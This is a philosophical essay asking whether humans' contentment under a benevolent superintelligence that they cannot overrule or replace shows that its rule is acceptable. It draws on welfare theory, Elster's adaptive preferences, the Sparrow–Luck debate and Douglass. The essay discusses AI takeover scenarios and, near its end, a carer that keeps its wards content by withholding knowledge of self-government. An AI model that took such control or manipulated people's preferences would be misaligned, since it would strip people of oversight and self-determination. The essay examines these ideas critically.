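# Contented wards and adaptive preferences: does satisfaction under a superintelligence's care show that the care is acceptable?

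## The question: what would it show if people did not mind being wards?

In November 1970 *Life* magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Brad Darrach's article about Shakey, a wheeled robot built at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach (1970) reported Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. "If we're lucky," Minsky reportedly added, "they might decide to keep us as pets."

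Minsky may not have used those words. Muehlhauser's (2016) review of old AI forecasts lists plain errors in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", and complaints from the scientists in it. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and later said Darrach had made up another line, a forecast of human-level machines in three to eight years. None of the denials Muehlhauser quotes mentions pets.

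In the article, the remark is a warning about a future in which computers run the economy and the nuclear defences, one of them puts its own efficiency above its ethical duties, and people cannot switch it off without wrecking whatever it runs. Minsky saw no guarantee that such machines would consider human interests unless people provided one. But suppose people did provide one, and the machines looked after everybody well. Some people expect that humans would not mind being looked after this way and conclude that it would be acceptable.

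Humans in such a world are in a position like that of a ward, a person whose important affairs another party decides, for the ward's benefit, and who can neither overrule nor dismiss that party. Young children are wards in this sense. The party that decides is the carer, which here is a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field of thought. People who conclude that the arrangement is acceptable usually rely on welfarism, the view that arrangements should be judged only by how well off they make the people in them. Welfarists argue that being a ward is fine if the wards fare well and do not mind. Critics in the republican tradition of political philosophy answer that a kind master is still a master. Several questions need to be settled before that dispute can start, the first being what it would show if the wards did not mind.

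### A contented ward

Imagine a woman called Ruth, who is fifty-one and in excellent health. She lives in a town where nobody is poor and violence is almost unknown. She has a husband and two close friends, repairs violins in her workshop, and sings in a choir on Thursdays. She decides what to repair, what to sing and whom to invite to supper.

A superintelligence decides the larger matters, such as where the town may build, what its schools teach, how its doctors treat the sick, and whether a family should live there or somewhere else. It once judged that Ruth should move, and she moved. It cares about the people in its charge, is very good at the job, and listens to them before it decides. No person, court or parliament can reverse its decisions or replace it. It has run the town since before Ruth was born, so it chose her school and the stories she heard as a child, gave her a violin,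 and probably had something to do with her meeting her husband. Ruth says she doesn't mind any of this, and she means it.

The case is set up largely on the welfarist's terms. The carer is neither cruel nor incompetent, and Ruth is not afraid, lying or on any drug. How her wishes came about is deliberately left open. The carer may have set out to produce a woman who would not mind, or her not minding may be a by-product of her upbringing, as most people's tastes are. Her contentment is stipulated, and whether real people would feel as she does in her position is a question for psychologists.

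### What makes a life go well

Whether Ruth is doing well depends on what well-being is. Philosophers use the term for whatever is good for a person in itself. Wealth does not qualify because, as Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains, it is valuable only as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* also distinguishes what is good for a person from what is morally good. A gift to charity may be morally good, but whether it was good for the giver is a separate question. Similarly, finding that an arrangement is good for Ruth leaves open whether it treats her rightly, unless welfarism is true.

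Most discussions start from a classification of theories of well-being that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. As quoted in *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, hedonistic theories hold that what is best for someone is what would make his life happiest, and desire-fulfilment theories hold that it is what would best fulfil his desires throughout his life. Objective list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for people, whether or not they want them. Contentment, meaning a person's own satisfaction with their life or situation, counts differently in each kind of theory, and how it counts also depends on whether the word refers to a feeling or a judgement.

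For a hedonist, felt contentment is a pleasant state and so is part of the good itself. Judged contentment counts only so far as it feels good or leads to something that does. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, measured pleasures by how long they last and how intense they are, and neither measure has anything to do with where the pleasure came from or who controls the supply. If Ruth's days are as pleasant as they sound, Bentham has no reason to call her badly off. (John Stuart Mill, who thought some pleasures better in kind than others, might have had one.)

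The best-known objection to this is Robert Nozick's 1974 experience machine, which would give a person whatever experiences they liked while their body lay in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in for life, which suggests that they want something besides experiences. Hedonists can answer that people refuse because they are attached to the lives they already have. Ruth's violins and husband are real, but the objection still applies to her, because anyone who would refuse to plug in cannot also hold that her feelings alone determine how well she is doing.

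On desire theories, a desire is satisfied when the thing desired actually happens, even if the person feels nothing or never finds out. A person can therefore feel satisfied when her desire is not. Suppose Ruth wants her choir to sing well. It sings badly, but the carer, out of kindness, has filled the hall with people who would applaud anything, and Ruth goes home content. Her contentment is at best a sign that she is getting what she wants, and a carer of this kind could easily produce it when she isn't.

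Desire theorists also have to say which desires count. Parfit imagined injecting someone with a drug that causes no pleasure or pain but leaves them, every morning, with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which he supplies for life. If all desires count according to their strength, the addict's life has improved, which hardly anyone can believe. The working paper *Life satisfaction and its discontents* describes his way around the problem, which is to count only global desires, meaning desires about one's life as a whole or about some part of it considered as a whole. People who think about their lives as a whole do not want to be addicts. The carer could similarly give Ruth any number of easily satisfied wishes and grant every one. But counting only global desires does not solve the problem in her case, because she also wants the life she has when she considers it as a whole, and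 the carer helped shape that desire as much as the small ones.

*Life satisfaction and its discontents* is mostly about the view, more popular among social scientists than philosophers, that well-being consists in a person's overall judgement of how their life is going. Surveys collect these judgements by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. The paper argues that this theory gives the same results as the global desire theory, and that these two theories, if they are distinct, are the only ones on which people decide for themselves what makes their lives go well. The appeal of this can be seen in the case of a painter who is poor, rejected and miserable but still judges that painting is a better life for her than accountancy would be, a judgement that a hedonist has to reject.

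This theory gives the most weight to the claim that "they would not mind". If Ruth's verdict is authoritative and favourable, it settles the matter, at least for now. The paper also describes a man who loved his hard-partying student years at the time but decides in old age that they were going badly all along. The theory lets him revise his verdict, which counts as one of its attractions, so a Ruth who left the town at sixty might revise hers too.

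The paper ultimately rejects the theory, partly because if a person's verdict makes it true that their life is going well, anyone could have the best possible life by deciding to think so. One can reply that people cannot change such verdicts at will. That is probably right about people acting on their own, but it helps little in Ruth's case, where the carer might be able to change her verdict for her.

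On an objective list theory, contentment is one good among several, or matters only because it helps a person enjoy the others. Typical lists include knowledge, love and friendship, and Ruth has all of them. The psychologist Martin Seligman, who rejects the idea that a good life is just a contented one, lists positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, and Ruth might do well on all five. So an objective list theory does not by itself imply that her situation is bad. That depends on whether the list includes running one's own life, and on how much that counts compared with living in a town without poverty.

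Disagreements between theories of well-being matter less in ordinary lives because the goods they name tend to occur together. People with friends, health and work they care about mostly feel better, get more of what they want and report more satisfaction than people without them. If a carer can supply any one of these goods without the others, the theories may disagree about how well its wards are living. An Introduction to Utilitarianism's *Theories of well-being* (2023) suggests that whether people build a utopian or dystopian future may depend on which theory is correct.

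### Three claims in one sentence

"They would not mind" is a claim about wards' attitudes. People who use it to defend a superintelligence's care need a further claim to get from those attitudes to the conclusion that the care is acceptable, and at least three are available.

The boldest answer is that contentment is the good, so a contented ward has what matters and there is nothing more to find out. Hedonists can say this about the feeling of contentment, and life satisfaction theorists can say it about the judgement that one's life is going well. Desire theorists cannot say it, and neither can most objective list theorists.

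A weaker claim is that contentment is evidence of the good, whatever the good turns out to be. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* defends satisfaction surveys on this basis while denying that well-being consists in satisfaction. People know a lot about their own lives and judge them by their own standards, so their answers are probably informative. Economists have long used income as a proxy for welfare in the same way. This evidence can be outweighed, and it can lose its value if something other than the quality of people's lives determines their answers.

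Another claim is that contentment amounts to consent. This claim is about permission and may have nothing to do with a person's welfare. To consent is to agree to a particular arrangement, usually knowing roughly what it involves and being able to refuse. Someone can be content with an arrangement without having agreed to it. A patient who wakes to find that the surgeon removed a mole while she was under anaesthetic for another operation may not mind, but she did not consent. People also often consent without being content, like a conscientious juror who is bored and wants to go home. Respecting people's verdicts on their own lives is close to respecting their consent, but it is not the same thing. The working paper mentions the view that democratic legitimacy or justice requires respect for these verdicts even where overriding them would leave people better off. But Ruth's verdict that her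 life is good does not imply that she authorised anyone to run it.

A person can easily accept one of these claims and reject the others. Suppose a man of eighty says he likes the residential home his children moved him into while he was too ill to be asked. His daughter takes this as a sign that the food is decent, the staff are kind and he has found someone to play cards with. But she does not think his contentment is what makes his life there good; she would move him out if she learned that the staff kept him cheerful with pills and nobody ever spoke to him. She also does not think he agreed to go, since nobody asked him. So she accepts contentment as evidence, but not as what makes his life good or as consent. Her brother, a hedonist, would leave their father there despite the pills, but he would also deny that their father had consented.

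Taking the daughter's attitude toward Ruth gives a mixed answer. Ruth's contentment is some reason to think that her life has good things in it. How strong a reason depends on how closely her situation resembles that of the old man on pills, which we cannot tell from the description of the case. Her contentment does not show that she agreed to the arrangement, which began before she was born and would continue even if she objected.

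### Where the views part

Four questions divide people who think Ruth's contentment settles the matter from people who think it does not.

1. How can anyone tell a deformed preference from an authentic one? Wishes often shrink to fit what is available, a process that the social theorist Jon Elster analysed under the name of adaptive preferences, but everybody's wishes have causes of some kind. Anyone who wants to discount Ruth's "no" needs a test that does not also discount the wishes of people who grew up free.

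2. Does contentment count as evidence when the carer produced it? The daughter trusted her father's good mood because she assumed that his circumstances had caused it. If the carer would have made Ruth content whatever her life was like, her contentment carries little information about her life, though it is unclear how close to that an ordinary upbringing under a superintelligence would come.

3. Would people without control over their lives be content at all? The welfarist reply takes for granted that they would be. Psychologists have studied what happens to people who lose control, or who feel that they have little of it, and if the usual result is misery then Ruth is a much less likely figure than she seems.

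4. Can a contented dependant be wronged? A welfarist who is sure that Ruth fares well has nothing left to ask about her. Others think that she may have a complaint about who decides, whether or not it would ever occur to her to make it.

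## The case that contented wards have no complaint

A welfarist answers no to the last of these questions. If Ruth fares well and does not mind who runs her town, then nobody has wronged her. The best argument for this answer goes roughly like this:

1. A person has a complaint about an arrangement only if it is worse for her than what she could realistically have had instead.
2. Nothing is good for a person in itself unless it connects with something she finds attractive, or would find attractive if she were rational and knew the facts.
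3. Control over the larger matters in their lives holds no such attraction for contented wards, and knowing more would not change that.
4. So when a carer has that control, the wards miss nothing that is good for them in itself.
5. In other respects they do better under the carer than they realistically would without it.
6. So contented wards have no complaint.

Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3, and the conclusion follows from steps 1, 4 and 5. The argument does not depend on hedonism or any other single theory of well-being. It uses contentment only at step 3, as a sign that wards do not care about having control, so a welfarist can use the argument without claiming that contentment is the good itself or amounts to consent.

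Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, said something close to the conclusion at a technology conference in Austin in June 2015. According to ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*, he told the audience that people want to be "the family pet" and to have somebody take care of them all the time. After having the idea a few years earlier, he had started feeding his dog filet steak and chicken every night, treating it as he would want to be treated. Fortune (2015) reported that the thought of AI in charge of everything had scared him at first but now comforted him. He thought that future was hundreds of years away and expected machines that clever to know they had to keep nature, including humans. Wozniak was probably half joking. He was guessing what people want and how well the machines would treat them (steps 3 and 5), and he gave no reason to think that nothing else matters.

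A contributor to an internet forum on AI risk argued more bluntly that a happy pet is better off than a dead human. The contributor was imagining a world in which people know how to build AIs that care about humans enough to keep them as pets, but not AIs that care more. They saw nothing in human values that seemed to rule out such a life. Many people today do not live by their own strength, and their lives still have value. Most people were also raised by much more powerful beings, their parents, and the contributor guessed that good associations with this are more common than bad ones.

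### Goods that leave people cold

Step 2 goes back to the philosopher Peter Railton, who wrote in 1986 that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to imagine that his good might not engage him in any way. In *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, Fanciullo explains the appeal of this idea with the example of Ann, who finds her job tedious and meaningless, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only shames her. It would be absurd to tell Ann that work, family and religion are good for her anyway because they are good for most people. A welfarist thinks it is just as absurd to tell Ruth that she would be better off with a vote on where the town may build, if planning bores her.

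How much this helps the welfarist depends on exactly what the requirement says. In the philosopher Dale Dorsey's version, a thing is good for a person only if she takes the right sort of valuing attitude towards that very thing. Fanciullo thinks this is too strong. He imagines someone who enjoys food, dancing and books all her life but never happens to value the enjoyment. On Dorsey's version, this life may be no better than one spent staring emotionlessly at a wall. Infants, cats and dogs are also a problem, because they probably cannot value anything, yet health is surely good for an infant. Fanciullo proposes a weaker requirement, that the person must feel some positive engagement in connection with the good but need not value the good as such.

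I take it that on Dorsey's version, having a say in how the town is run is not good for Ruth in itself, simply because she does not value it.

On Fanciullo's version, the question is whether Ruth enjoys anything connected with running her own life. She plainly does, since she likes choosing which violins to repair and whom to invite to supper. A critic can therefore accept the weaker requirement and still hold that self-direction is good for Ruth and that she has less of it than she could have. The welfarist will answer that Ruth already has the small choices she enjoys, and that nothing shows she would enjoy the large ones.

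Railton also asked what a person would find attractive "if he were rational and aware", so step 3 has to add that knowing more would not change the wards' minds. Ruth's contentment alone cannot show this, because she has never lived any other way.

### The ward's own verdict

Suppose a visitor tells Ruth that her life is going badly because she has no say in the larger decisions. She thinks it over and disagrees. Many people would find the visitor presumptuous, and some philosophers have developed this reaction into a theory. L. W. Sumner holds that a person's own point of view is authoritative on whether her life is going well for her. Richard Arneson calls the general idea agent sovereignty. In *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, Plant (2025) quotes both philosophers, along with a group of economists who prefer life satisfaction as a measure of well-being because it is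 "democratic", meaning it lets individuals assess their lives by what they themselves consider important.

One argument for step 1 is that if Ruth sees nothing to complain about, anyone who complains on her behalf fails to respect her verdict, because they put their judgement above hers. A strict welfarist cannot really use this argument, since on welfarism disrespect matters only when it makes somebody worse off. It works only against opponents who already think that respect matters in its own right, and they can use it against the carer. A visitor who disagrees with Ruth leaves her where she is, whereas the carer would move her if it disagreed with her about whether she should move. The welfarist can reply that a contented ward agrees with the carer, so it never overrides her. That may be true of Ruth so far, but the town has no provision for what happens if she comes to disagree.

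It is also not entirely clear what someone is judging when she says "I don't mind." The philosopher Daniel Haybron objects to life satisfaction theories on the grounds that satisfaction measures whether a life is good enough, and that someone might be satisfied with a life she thinks is going badly because things could be worse. Plant replies that on a life satisfaction theory this person is inconsistent, since she judges her life to be going both well and badly. I think his reply works for survey answers on a scale from 0 to 10.

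It does not work for "I don't mind", which a person can say without claiming that her life is going well.

### The alternatives

Whether wards have a complaint depends largely on what they could realistically have had instead. Welfarists refuse to compare Ruth's life with one in which she governs herself completely, because nobody leads such a life. People today live under laws they had little part in making, and many are poor, ill or frightened. Ruth's life looks good compared with theirs, and better still compared with extinction.

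*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, argues that humans could end up living very well but permanently without power. Superintelligent AIs would have no use for people, so they would not make people suffer as a side effect of exploiting them, as factory farmers do with animals. Keeping people alive and comfortable would also take very little of the AIs' resources, so a slight concern for human welfare would be enough. The post compares this to the concern that would stop humans from wiping out a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if sparing it were easy and safe. Some commenters doubted that AIs would have even this much concern, pointing to how humans have treated indigenous peoples and species that are now extinct.

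If the post is right, it supports step 5, but its writer still regards the outcome as a serious loss. Humanity would get a tiny share of the reachable universe, and no human could ever grow to the level of the AIs in charge. If people put off building such AIs, perhaps for as little as a thousand years, they might get much more. Comparing wardship only with present lives or with extinction leaves out the option of waiting.

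In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024), a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, compares building a superintelligence to boarding a plane. People board despite the risk that everyone dies in a crash because the best case is a safe arrival and the odds are good. If the best case were a hijacking that ended with everyone walking free after a few traumatic days, people would stay at home whatever the odds. So if being a ward is bad, that alone may be a reason not to build the carer, even if being a ward is better than extinction. Passengers on a hijacked plane are right to prefer a few bad days to a crash, but people who haven't boarded can avoid both by staying off the plane.

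### A kind master

Republicans reject step 1 because they think a person can complain of being at another's mercy however well her life goes. A welfarist can answer that people accept this kind of dependence all the time. A patient under anaesthetic cannot overrule the surgeon, and hardly anyone can check the work of the engineers who certify bridges. But patients can change doctors or sue them, and voters can replace the government that oversees the engineers. Ruth has no such power over her carer. A closer parallel for the welfarist is religious belief, since believers accept dependence on a God whom nobody can dismiss.

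In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the republican case against friendly superintelligence, and Luck replied with an argument involving God. Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit, the leading contemporary republican, who holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices in ways the other has no control over. A horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes is not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any time. A friendly superintelligence would dominate people in the same way even if it never used its power. Sparrow concludes that people would effectively be its pets, and that anyone who wants to be free should not want it to exist.

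Luck goes through the ways to avoid domination that Sparrow considers. The machine might interfere only when this is in people's interests, but Sparrow says that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. It might first ask people what they want and listen to them, as Ruth's carer does. Sparrow replies that citizens of a free state can also, in the end, overthrow a government that fails to convince them, and he doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. Its makers might build it so that it could never want to act against human interests. Sparrow doubts that people could impose such limits on its desires, and is unsure whether something with those limits would be an agent at all. He also cites Pettit's "eyeball test", on which free people can look one another in the eye as equals, and says no human could do that with a superintelligence.

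Luck answers that all of this applies to God. He means a being at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly superintelligence, but one that might never intervene in the world. Such a God would be benevolent, but people could not control or remove him, or look him in the eye as equals. He would be unable to form an immoral desire, though philosophers do not usually conclude from this that he is not an agent. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should want God not to exist. Those who want God to exist, whether or not they believe he does, have to reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck suggests rejecting the first, that we should want to be free.

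Luck defends this with two imagined futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps humans to transform themselves, luxury corrupts them, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comforts. In one future the superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. In the other it can, and it stops them. The second future is better, so Luck thinks we should want "optimal" freedom, as much as is compatible with a power that interferes when interfering is right. He also draws on the philosopher Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should keep some arbitrary power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of adequate care and intimacy. Luck grants that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

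Luck appeals to right reasons, not to contentment. The humans in his second future want their war, and he admits that stopping them is not better for them in terms of their interests at the time. So he supports a conclusion close to the welfarist's, that living under a friendly superintelligence might be acceptable, but not the welfarist's premise that it is acceptable because people fare well and do not mind. He also counts the lost freedom as a real drawback, which step 4 denies. If the carer had moved Ruth for a bad reason, Luck would have to object even though she does not.

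Luck's argument probably would not justify Ruth's town either. The futures he describes involve an atrocity against others, whereas Ruth's carer decides what schools teach and where families live. Luck thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly, because the benefit would not be worth the loss of freedom. If a power gave people as much freedom as it rightly could, it would probably hand many of the carer's decisions back to the town.

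Believers can also reply to Luck that they want God but not a superintelligence. On the conception he borrows from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, God's goodness follows from his omniscience and perfect freedom, so it cannot lapse, whereas a superintelligence would be friendly only if its makers had built it correctly. Luck does not claim that building one would be good, and says he is not particularly confident that it would be the right kind of agent to dominate people.

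In a two-page reply, *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call Luck's approach highly problematic if people have a grasp of how the superintelligence works, and even more problematic if they don't. Ignorance is a problem for Luck because his argument permits domination only by an agent that acts for the right reasons, and people who don't understand how a machine works are badly placed to tell what its reasons are. Ignorance may also be a problem for the welfarist. Wards can tell whether they are content, but step 5 also includes the claim that they do better than they otherwise would, and they may have no way of checking that except by asking the carer.

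### Deciding to have a good life

Some welfarists go further than the six steps and hold that a person's life goes well because she judges that it does. On that view Ruth's satisfaction needs no support from facts about the town. Plant, whose article pursues the same objection as *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, calls the problem with this view "whimsicality". Suppose that yesterday you decided that all that matters is having studied some philosophy, which you have, and concluded that your life could not be going better. Today you decide that all that matters is being King of England, and conclude that your life could not be going worse. If your verdict settles how well your life is going, it went from the best possible life to the worst overnight, although only your opinion changed.

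The obvious reply is that people don't improve their lives just by changing their minds about what matters. Plant answers that a theory of well-being should give the right result in imaginary cases too, just as critics of hedonism may use an experience machine that nobody has built. He adds that if the theory were true, people ought to do this. They would have no need to find a better job, fall in love or get fitter, since changing their minds would work as well and take almost no effort.

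As a safeguard, Sumner's theory requires a person's endorsement of her life to be authentic. Her satisfaction must not depend on ignorance, like that of a man who is happy in his marriage only because he does not know that his wife is unfaithful. Her endorsement must also be her own, not the product of manipulation. Whether wards raised by their carer could meet this second condition is a separate difficulty. Plant objects that even a well-informed person whom nobody has manipulated could decide that her life is going well because Paris is the capital of France. To rule this out, the theorist has to say that some reasons for being satisfied are bad, and then the person is no longer the authority on her own life.

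A theorist might instead require sincerity, so that the person must really believe that the thing matters and cannot just announce it. This is the most natural reply, because most of us cannot choose our deepest convictions. But Plant describes a gay man from a devout family who cannot shake off the belief that homosexuality is immoral, although he would like to. If his sincere belief determines how well his life is going, it is going badly, yet he seems to be the sort of person who should be able to conclude that it is going well. If his considered view determines this instead, the problem of whimsicality returns, because people can again choose their verdicts.

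One could also let a wiser version of the person judge. In *An improved whole life satisfaction theory of happiness*, Suikkanen uses a more informed and rational version of the agent, though he does so to account for people who are too spontaneous or preoccupied to consider how their lives are going. Such an adviser would be less fickle. But the adviser is not the person, and Plant asks whether going to the opera is good for you if your rational counterpart would want to go and you don't.

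Plant thinks the choice comes down to a version of a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*: is my life going well because I judge that it is, or do I judge that it is because it is going well? He takes the second view. Hedonists and objective list theorists can agree with him, since wishing to be happy, or to have friends, does not make it so. The second view is also compatible with the six steps, because step 2 says only that a good must appeal to the person, not that whatever appeals to her is good. But a welfarist who takes this view has to defend step 5 by pointing to what is good in Ruth's life, such as her friends, her work and her health. Her statement that she is satisfied is then a report about those things, and it could be mistaken.

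## The contented slave and preferences that shrink to fit

Defenders of American slavery often claimed that slaves were happy. Even if one particular slave was happy, few people today would conclude that there was nothing wrong with owning her. This is why the contented slave is the usual objection to arguments from satisfaction to acceptability. Ruth's situation is much better than the slave's, since nobody beats her, works her without pay or can sell her children. But if contentment does not excuse the slaveholder, a welfarist has to explain why it should count for so much in Ruth's town. The answer depends on whether the slave's apparent contentment fails to show that she is free, that she is well off, or even that she is content.

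### Freedom by giving things up

In the 1950s, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin examined a simple account of freedom, on which a person is free if nobody stops her from doing what she wants. She can then become freer either by removing an obstacle or by no longer wanting what lies behind it. A slave who wants only what her master allows is perfectly free on this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* repeats Berlin's comparison with a man who can end the pain of a wounded leg by healing the wound or by cutting off the leg. Berlin thought that Stoics and Buddhist sages, who try to rid themselves of worldly desires, were choosing the second method.

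If losing a desire makes someone freer, then a ruler can free his subjects by conditioning them out of any wish he won't grant. Berlin found this conclusion unacceptable. Philosophers who agree with him usually say that a person's freedom depends on whether anyone would stop her from doing whatever she might come to want, even if she doesn't want it now. Some theorists who disagree with Berlin accept that the contented slave is free.

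By Berlin's standard Ruth is unfree in the larger matters, because if she came to want a different school for the town's children, she could get it only if the carer agreed. This is true even though she has no such wish today. A welfarist can concede this, since an unfree person can be happy. Berlin's argument works against people who say that wards are free because they do not mind, but not against people who say that wards are well off and that freedom matters only when somebody misses it.

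### The fox's opinion of the grapes

Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox and the grapes to criticize utilitarianism in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), an essay he developed in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. A fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster argues that a utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants should see no loss in keeping the fox away from the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he is sure he will never get any, so it is hard to justify excluding him by appealing to an opinion that the exclusion caused.

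In Elster's psychological explanation, people find it hard to live with wanting many things they cannot have, and they relieve the tension by coming to think less of those things. He says this happens without their awareness, more like a drive than a decision. Because no one controls the process, it often goes too far, and people end up meeker than their circumstances require.

A man who does not get the promotion he hoped for might tell himself that his superiors fear his ability. This is wishful thinking, because he has changed his view of the facts. He might decide that the top job was never worth having. This is an adaptive preference, or sour grapes, because he has changed his view of what is good. Or he might notice that he is miserable, understand why, and deliberately arrange his life to enjoy the free time that a humbler job leaves him. Elster calls this character planning. It usually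 raises a person's opinion of what he has, whereas sour grapes lower his opinion of what he lacks. Elster thinks character planning can make someone happier without reducing his autonomy.

Learning also changes preferences, and Elster has no objection to it. He takes an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a farm labourer does not want to move to the city. Suppose he moves and comes to like it. If he has learned what city life is like, going back to the farm will not by itself restore his old preference. If he has only resigned himself to the city, he will probably resign himself to the farm again once he is back. Irreversibility is an imperfect sign of learning, since addictions can be irreversible too, but Elster relies on it here. He thinks the preferences of someone who knows both kinds of life should count for more than those of someone who knows only one.

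A person can also limit her own options on purpose, which Elster calls precommitment. Some people marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Their wish leads to the restriction, whereas the fox's opinion results from one. Elster adds that a restriction can later sustain the wish that led to it, as when a couple would have drifted apart if they had been free to. If the founders of Ruth's town considered the matter and voted irrevocably to hand everything to the carer, they precommitted themselves, but Ruth, who was born afterwards, did not.

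Elster also separates adaptive preferences from those that someone else has deliberately produced. He follows the historian Paul Veyne in doubting that rulers can produce contentment on purpose. He thinks subjects resign themselves because they find frustration unbearable, though their resignation is convenient for the ruler. This may be right about Roman emperors, but a superintelligence could probably produce contentment much more effectively. Elster thinks that deliberately manipulating people's wants can be condemned out of hand as a violation of their autonomy.

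Ruth may not be like the fox. Suppose she has a neighbour, Tom, who at twenty campaigned for an elected council. The carer politely refused. Now fifty, Tom says councils are full of people who like the sound of their own voices. He fits Elster's account very well. But Ruth may never have wanted a council, in which case she had no frustration for Elster's mechanism to relieve. Her upbringing may have prevented the wish from forming at all. To judge whether that is better or worse than what happened to Tom, we need a way to tell deformed preferences from authentic ones, and Elster's account of the fox does not supply one.

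### What resignation costs

Someone could accept all of this and still ask why it matters how Tom came to be happy. Elster answers with a stylised version of the Industrial Revolution. In it, people want little before industrialisation and are satisfied with what they have. Industrialisation makes them richer, but their wants grow faster than their incomes, and they end up less satisfied than their grandparents were. They would still hate to go back, and would like even more industry.

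Utilitarians who only rank options cannot say whether the change was good, because people's old preferences favour the old life and their new ones favour the new life. Utilitarians who add up amounts of satisfaction have to say it was bad. Elster thinks this is wrong, because people who have stopped scaling down their wishes have gained autonomy, and the smallest loss of welfare cannot always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy. He also says that nobody wants to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers, and that people who resign themselves are taking one.

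Elster admits that the argument has a gap. People's frustration might come from unrealistic expectations and not from larger wants, and a utilitarian could perhaps dismiss it as irrational. The argument is also harder to use against a welfarist for a more basic reason. Elster grants that satisfaction from resignation may feel exactly like any other satisfaction, so his objection depends on the claim that autonomy matters apart from welfare, which welfarists deny. Still, the example shows that welfarists must accept that industrialisation was a mistake if the villagers really were more content before it, and that a harmless tranquilliser would be as good as a reform if it left people equally satisfied.

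Other philosophers think Elster is too hard on people like Tom. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, argues that the fox's mistake is believing something false about the grapes. A wiser fox would stop wanting them without claiming they were sour. Breakey calls this Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, who taught that it is foolish to keep desires one cannot satisfy. Such desires bring disappointment and worry, and get in the way of desires that could be satisfied. Even Martha Nussbaum, who criticises adaptive preferences, accepts that a child who gives up wanting to fly is better off for it.

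Elster allows that people can reshape their wants deliberately, but thinks they rarely do. Breakey replies that there are many degrees of deliberateness between a Stoic's training and a blind drive. People burn an ex-lover's photographs or tell themselves to grow up, and it is unclear why these acts would involve too little awareness to count as autonomous.

This is a good defence of Tom, if he adapted in this way, but it does not help the carer much. If Tom had followed the Stoics, he would say that a council would have been a good thing but that wanting one was making him wretched. His contentment would be sensible, but it would not be evidence that the town is better off without a council, and Tom himself would still think that it isn't. Breakey also sees reasons for caution about giving adaptive preferences certain roles in politics, even when they are autonomous and matter to the person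 who has them.

A preference with a bad history can still deserve respect. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich from it. As an adult she loves the game, and stopping her from playing would harm her. Taking away Ruth's violins would harm her too, even if the carer had steered her towards them for its own reasons. But Amy's love of tennis does not mean that her parents treated her well.

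### What Douglass saw

Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838. In his first autobiography, the *Narrative* of 1845, he wrote that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one." In his view, a master has to keep the slave from reasoning about his condition, so that the slave sees no inconsistency in slavery and feels that it is right.

As a boy in Baltimore, Frederick Douglass saw his master, Hugh Auld, try to keep him contented by keeping him ignorant. Auld's wife, Sophia, had begun teaching Douglass to read, and Auld made her stop. He said that a slave who could read would be unmanageable and of no value to his owner, and that reading would only make the boy discontented and unhappy. Douglass learned anyway, and found that Auld had been right about the unhappiness. Once he had read arguments against slavery, he could not stop thinking about it,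 and he sometimes envied other slaves their ignorance.

Kind treatment did not make Douglass content. He called William Freeland, a farmer who hired him in the 1830s, the best master he ever had until he became his own master, yet he plotted an escape while working on Freeland's farm. In *My Bondage and My Freedom* (1855), he wrote that a slave with a bad master wants a good one, and a slave with a good master wants to be his own master. Elster discusses a similar finding, that American soldiers in the branches with the best chances of promotion were the most frustrated about promotion. One of Elster's explanations is that people stop scaling down their wishes when a better life starts to look possible.

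Douglass also explains why so many slaves said they were content. Colonel Edward Lloyd owned so many slaves that some did not know him by sight. Lloyd once met one of them on the road and asked whether the colonel treated him well. The man said no, and that he was worked too hard. A few weeks later the overseer told him that he was being sold to a Georgia trader because of what he had said. Douglass says that slaves, when asked, almost always said they were contented and their masters were kind, partly because of incidents like this. Owners also sent spies among them to find out what they really thought.

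The story about Lloyd weakens the analogy between slaves and wards. It shows that slaves' statements were poor evidence of how they felt, because an honest answer could separate them from their families. A benevolent carer does not punish people for honest answers, and Ruth is not afraid of her carer. So the fact that slaves who said they were content were often lying does not show that Ruth probably is too. The story also means that the contented slave of the philosophers' objection may have been rare. If most slaves who said they were content were miserable, slavery offers fewer examples than one might expect of people who were truly content while someone else ran their lives.

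Douglass's remark about thoughtlessness is different, because a master can keep people from thinking without being cruel. Auld gave two reasons for stopping the lessons. The first was his own interest in a manageable slave, which a benevolent carer would not share. The second was that reading would make the boy unhappy, and a benevolent carer might sincerely believe the same about its wards. If it judges its success by how content they are, and learning how other peoples governed themselves would make some of them restless, it has a reason to leave that out of their lessons. It could do so without destroying any books, by filling the school day with other subjects such as music.

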